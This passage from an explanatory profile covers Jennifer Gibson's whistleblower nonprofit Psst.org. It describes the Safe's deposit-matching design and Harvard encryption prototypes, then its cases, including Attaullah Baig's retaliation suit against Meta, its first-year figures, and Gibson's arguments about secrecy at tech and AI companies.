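Gibson based the Safe loosely on Callisto Vault, an encrypted tool that lets college students record sexual assaults and matches reports that identify the same perpetrator. Matching is harder for the Safe because concerns about a company don't have a unique identifier the way a person does. For the software, Psst used Hush Line, an open-source tip line from the nonprofit Science & Design that lets sources send encrypted messages to journalists and lawyers. After the initial deposit, conversations have to move to another channel, such as the messaging app Signal.

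Accounts differ on whether insiders can also store information without asking for any action. In February 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that they could leave a deposit locked in the vault. GIJN tested the Safe around the end of that year and found that an archiving option was "not yet operational". On the Safe's entry screen, Psst offers to hold deposits "100% privately", with a date stamp, for people who might want to act later. But Psst's *Safe*, the page that introduces the service, lists only two choices, speaking to a lawyer now or waiting for a match, so those are the two an insider can count on.

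### Taking the lawyer out of the matching

Gibson has wanted to automate the matching from the start. In January 2025 she had a blueprint for closed, secure language models to compare the deposits, so that a lawyer would read one only after a match. "The idea is to remove me from the process," she told TIME. Software that read the full text could also connect Ana's deposit with Ben's even if they chose different tags.

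Psst worked on this with engineers at Harvard for four months in 2025, according to the Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*. Nora Trapp, a senior engineer on the project, describes the main result, a system called the Rendezvous Protocol. The insider's device encrypts the deposit so that only Psst can read it, then splits the encrypted text into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. The only readable information on the servers is the employer and the type of concern. When enough deposits match on both, the servers release the fragments, and Psst reassembles and decrypts the text.

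Psst can't read a deposit before then because it doesn't have the fragments, and the servers can't read it because they don't have the key. The system also doesn't need every server to cooperate. With five servers and a quorum of three, for example, two dishonest servers couldn't release a deposit early or block its release.

The protocol protects deposits better than the current Safe, but it still matches them by label, so it would miss Ben's deposit if he chose "fraud". The lab also explored running the matching software in a sealed part of a computer's processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect. That might let the software compare full texts, but users would have to trust the chip makers, and Trapp notes that some have a history of security flaws.

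Another problem is verifying that depositors work where they claim to. Whistleblowing International Network's *Psst*, a directory entry, describes deposits as "vetted for authenticity" without explaining how. The Harvard engineers built prototypes that let people prove their employment without giving a name. One detects that the person is connecting from the company's network, and disguises the connection as a visit to an ordinary website. Another relies on LinkedIn or GitHub having already verified someone's work email. In a third, the employee emails a randomly generated grocery list from a work account to a personal one, and the mail server's digital signature shows where it came from. The network method seems to conflict with Psst's advice to stay off an employer's network, even if the employer sees only a harmless address.

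Psst has been slow to turn these prototypes into a product. In its funding appeal, it promised a second version of the Safe, with better authentication and a language model, for early 2025. It later advertised for an engineer to build the next version with secure hardware. Its website lists pattern recognition across deposits as a feature of "upcoming versions".

### The risks that remain

For now, depositors have to trust Psst's lawyers, who hold a decryption key. TIME pointed out that an adversary could sue Psst for the key. Privilege would be a strong defence in an ordinary court, but it only works against opponents who respect the law. The Harvard protocol would help because Psst would have less to hand over before a match.

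The Safe runs in a web browser, which makes it somewhat less secure than an app such as Signal. An attacker who controlled either the browser or the server that delivers the page might read the text before it is encrypted. Micah Lee, an engineer on Hush Line, told TIME that the tool fills an important need but has "some security and usability tradeoffs".

Matching does not prevent retaliation either. If Ana and Ben speak out, their employer can still dismiss or sue them, and two people in a small team may not be much harder to identify than one.

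AIWI's *Psst*, an entry in a directory for AI whistleblowers, says that Psst.org may not be the best fit for cases involving classified information and that its Safe does not accept document dumps. These limits probably exclude many of the national security whistleblowers whose treatment Gibson gives as her reason for changing fields.

Gibson accepts that the Safe has limitations but argues that the status quo is riskier. If the public keeps relying on the few people willing to wreck their careers, she told TIME, "there aren't going to be enough of them". Her argument is persuasive for someone who has already decided to speak, since free legal advice and a possible ally are better than acting alone, but less so for someone who would otherwise have stayed silent. The public may gain from that person's information, but making a deposit creates a record that exposes them to a new risk, and the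 benefit of waiting depends on a colleague also finding the Safe. By late 2025, Gibson had reported at least one match.

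## What has she done and argued at Psst.org?

Psst announced Gibson's move from legal director to executive director on 27 February 2026, and its staff page still listed her in the new post in mid-2026. A few pages still give her old title, including Hush Line's *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson* and the directory on *Psst Safe*.

She runs a small organisation. In August 2025, Jones counted five employees and a network of outside lawyers who work for free or take a share of the award if the client wins. The mid-2026 staff page lists Gibson, Scorah, a staff attorney who also came from The Signals Network, a digital engagement manager and a law student on a summer fellowship. It lists no new legal director, so Gibson may still do much of that job. Petras, whom Jones had called a co-founder and director a year earlier, is also missing, with no reason given. Mary Inman, an American lawyer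 who has represented whistleblowers for 30 years, chairs the board. Two of the other founding board members, MacGann and the former Boeing manager Ed Pierson, are whistleblowers.

### Microsoft, The Knot and a militia

According to GIJN, Psst's first case concerned Microsoft's contracts with oil companies. A group of former employees disclosed that Microsoft was pitching its AI to the oil industry while promoting the same technology as a way to cut carbon emissions. One of them, Holly Alpine, went public, and the journalist Karen Hao told the story in The Atlantic. Psst says the contracts were meant to increase fossil fuel extraction dramatically. Neither GIJN nor TIME reports a response from Microsoft or any change to the contracts.

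Gibson cited this case to TIME as an example of safety in numbers, since Microsoft could not "go after one individual". That is plausible, but the case is a weak test of her theory because the group's members had already left Microsoft and could not be dismissed, and Alpine gave up her anonymity anyway. Selling software to oil companies is also legal, and Jones notes that American whistleblower protections often apply only when a company has broken a specific law. The group might therefore have had little protection even if its members had still worked at Microsoft.

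The second corporate case concerns The Knot, a wedding-planning website that sells advertising to businesses such as florists and photographers. Three former employees told The New Yorker about what *Psst Blog* describes as years of alleged fraudulent practices and financial misconduct. In later headlines, publications accused the site of misleading its advertisers and asked whether it had a "fake brides" problem. Psst says it helped the three as they came forward, but does not describe the help, The Knot's response or any result for the advertisers.

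Psst also says it helped protect John Williams, who told ProPublica about the inner workings of two prominent American militias. His case falls outside tech and government, the two fields Psst says it serves.

Psst does not credit any of these cases to a particular staff member. Gibson spoke to TIME about Microsoft, but that does not show that she led the work.

### Attaullah Baig against Meta

Gibson led Psst's work for Attaullah Baig, according to *Tech Whistleblower Support Organization Psst.org Appoints Jennifer Gibson as Executive Director*. Baig joined WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, in 2021 and says he was its head of security. He alleges that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, and that weak security let attackers take over the accounts of 100,000 users a day. He believed this violated a 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer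 protection agency, which had fined Meta $5 billion and required it to improve its privacy practices.

Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) and CyberScoop set out his account of what followed:

- **August and September 2022.** He presented his concerns to a group of Meta and WhatsApp executives. He says his supervisor repeatedly ignored him and steered him to less important work.
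- **January 2024.** He wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and to its general counsel. He accused the central security team of falsifying reports to cover up decisions not to fix the risk of data theft.
- **November 2024.** He reported Meta to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, for failing to tell investors about the risks.
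- **December 2024.** He told Zuckerberg about the SEC filing.
- **January 2025.** He told Meta that he had filed a retaliation complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that handles such complaints.
- **February 2025.** Meta dismissed him for poor performance.

Baig sued Meta and Zuckerberg in a federal court in California on 8 September 2025. He wants his job back, lost pay and damages. GIJN reports that Psst advised him on how to disclose what he knew, took him on as a client and found him a free employment lawyer. The law firm Schonbrun Seplow Harris Hoffman & Zeldes represents him alongside Psst.

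Gibson spoke for him in the press. She told Bloomberg that Meta could have fixed the problems or attacked the messenger, "and they chose the latter". She also said she could not think of another company with as many whistleblowers. She may be right, but Meta is very large and reporters have watched it closely since Haugen, so its many known whistleblowers do not prove that it behaves worse than its rivals.

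Meta denies the allegations. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp vice president, called the lawsuit "a familiar playbook" in which someone fired for poor performance goes public with distorted claims. The company said that several senior engineers had independently found Baig's work below expectations, according to an AFP report on Channels TV. It added that OSHA had dismissed his first complaint after finding no retaliation. Baig says in his lawsuit that the Labor Department had made no final decision within 180 days, which allowed him to go to court. Both statements can be true if the dismissal was not the department's final decision.

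The two sides also disagree about his job. A WhatsApp spokesperson said he was a "level 1 software engineering manager" with several directors above him. In response, Gibson sent Bloomberg a press release and emails in which Meta employees called him head of security. The emails are good evidence that colleagues used the title, but they do not settle how senior he was.

So far the court has considered only whether the law protects the kind of warning Baig gave. He relies on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. It protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud or violations of SEC rules, but it does not cover every report of danger to customers.

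Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler heard Meta's request to dismiss the case on 19 March 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026), and granted it four days later. She found that Baig had not alleged enough facts to show that he had reported securities fraud, wire fraud or a violation of the SEC's rules on disclosing cybersecurity risks (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026)). His reports also did not concern internal accounting controls, according to the summary in Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*. She dismissed the case without prejudice, so he could amend his complaint.

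By late October 2026 Baig was on the fourth version of his complaint, and Meta asked the judge to dismiss it permanently. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports two of Meta's arguments: that Baig is repeating theories the court has already rejected, and that he still has not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his reports. Meta's request is the latest known step in the case.

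In the March ruling, Beeler assumed that the alleged facts were true, as judges do at that stage, and considered only whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling did not decide whether WhatsApp was insecure or why Meta dismissed Baig. It does mean that an engineer who warns that users are in danger may have no protection under this law unless the warning also concerns fraud or a breach of rules that protect investors. This supports Gibson's view that insiders take on too much of the risk, but it also shows that a good lawyer can do little for a client the law does not cover.

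Meta's argument about what the managers knew raises a problem for Psst's model. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, because an employer can't easily punish someone it can't identify. But if the employer does dismiss an anonymous source, that person may struggle to prove that the managers knew who made the disclosure.

Baig complained under his own name for years and sued alone, so the case is also not an example of collective whistleblowing. Psst gave him the kind of support Gibson had already provided at The Signals Network.

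### The first year in numbers

Gibson told GIJN Psst had received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits in the Safe from 55 employees. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, and the vast majority of new clients wanted to stay anonymous. She could not give details of the Safe's first match and said Psst needed to make the feature better known.

A hundred requests is a respectable start for a new organisation with about five staff. But the numbers show demand for free, confidential legal advice more clearly than demand for matching, which was Psst's new idea. One known match is too few to show whether collective disclosure protects people or persuades more of them to speak.

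Matching could improve quickly if more people used it. Doubling the deposits from 55 to 110 would roughly quadruple the possible pairs, from 1,485 to 5,995. But most pairs are useless, because a match usually requires two people with the same employer. Psst would probably gain more from ten deposits at one company than from fifty spread across fifty companies.

By the end of the second year, Gibson hoped to have "a couple of hundred requests coming in" and more people using the matching. Psst had to keep up its first-year pace if she meant 200 requests in total, or double it if she meant 200 in the second year alone. Psst's website gives no newer count, so it is unclear whether she reached either target.

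### Her case against secrecy in tech

Gibson has made her public argument mostly in interviews. She spoke to TIME in January 2025, Columbia Journalism Review in February, Jones in August and GIJN around the end of the year. She also took part in RightsCon 2025, a conference on human rights and technology. That year she and Petras appeared on Great Women in Compliance, a podcast for corporate compliance staff, between the February and August interviews, judging by the order of entries on Psst's *Updates* page. An undated podcast, GRIP's *Jennifer Gibson on developing better strategies around whistleblower practices*, covers the US Justice Department's whistleblower pilot programme and its revised policy on corporate enforcement.

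Gibson starts from the view that companies locked down information after Haugen's leak, leaving insiders with "fewer and fewer big pieces of the puzzle". Others describe the same trend. Jones reports that companies increasingly divide up information, and that Meta had recently fired about 20 employees for sharing internal information with journalists. TIME describes monitoring software on work devices and AI used to look for unusual behaviour by staff. MacGann, who sits on Psst's board and so is not an independent witness, told a webinar that nobody could now carry out suitcases of hard drives and documents as he had.

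It is harder to show that Haugen's leak was the cause. Companies also restrict access to keep out hackers and competitors, and Gibson doesn't compare what employees could see before and after Haugen went public in 2021. Baig's case also complicates the argument, because he alleged that too many engineers could see users' private data, and the obvious remedy is to restrict access. Gibson could reply that a company can protect users' messages without hiding safety problems from its staff. But in practice the same controls may do both, and she has not explained in these interviews which restrictions she would accept.

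Gibson also objects to casting whistleblowers as heroes. She told GIJN that society has asked them to put themselves on "a sacrificial altar" to reveal harms that the public should already know about. "Raising red flags should not have to be a heroic act," she said. Her objection is partly practical. She told Columbia Journalism Review that if employers punish people who speak to journalists, others will stop coming forward. Jones cites Dutch research that found most whistleblowers suffer severe anxiety, depression or other mental health problems.

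Jones raises the counterargument that companies could fix problems before anyone needs to go outside, since many tech firms have anonymous tip lines and could make them work better. Baig's story, if true, shows how internal reporting can fail even when someone persists for years and writes to the chief executive. Psst advises people to consider avoiding their employer's HR hotline, which is sensible for someone who fears retaliation but could also mean that a well-meaning manager never hears about a problem he would have fixed. Gibson does not reject internal reform altogether. GRIP introduces its interview with her as partly about how she helps companies improve their policies.

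She applies the same reasoning to AI. She told TIME that "we need to understand what is happening inside of these frontier AI labs", the companies that build the most advanced models, and that their staff need to feel protected if they speak out. By August 2025 she was putting it more bluntly, telling Jones that an industry "possibly more powerful than the government" was developing the technology at great speed and without guardrails. If nobody was going to regulate it, she said, insiders would have to tell the public what was going on. When she became executive director, she said the workers inside these systems were best placed to open up "the black box of tech".

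Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, made a similar but more cautious point to Jones. He said that without regulation, whistleblowers are one of the few ways to see what happens inside companies. Employees can know about a failed safety test, or a manager's decision to ignore it, long before outsiders do. But they choose what to disclose, and they may misunderstand another team's work. An inspector with the power to demand documents could check their accounts and look for unreported problems. Whistleblowers are therefore a poor substitute for regular oversight, though they are a good source of warnings. Judging by her own remark to Jones, Gibson seems to see them as a response to missing regulation.

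Some evidence suggests that AI workers need outside advice. Most insiders at frontier labs do not know whether their company has an internal whistleblowing policy, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Karl Koch, whose organisation surveyed them. A free lawyer could help these workers, but people who have not heard of their own employer's policy may not have heard of Psst either.

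None of Psst's public cases is about the development of a frontier model. The Microsoft case was about who bought the company's AI, and Baig's was about the security of a messaging app. Psst may have anonymous clients at AI labs, but for now the public cannot judge how well its approach works there.

In her published remarks, Gibson talks about secrecy, corporate power and the treatment of workers, but not about how a model might become dangerous or what technical safeguards it would need. She also takes no position in these interviews on particular legislation, such as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress. Psst may become more involved in legal reform. Its advertisement for a 2026–27 legal fellow mentions planned work on non-disclosure agreements, which forbid employees to reveal confidential information, and on amicus briefs, in which outsiders to a lawsuit offer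 arguments to the court.
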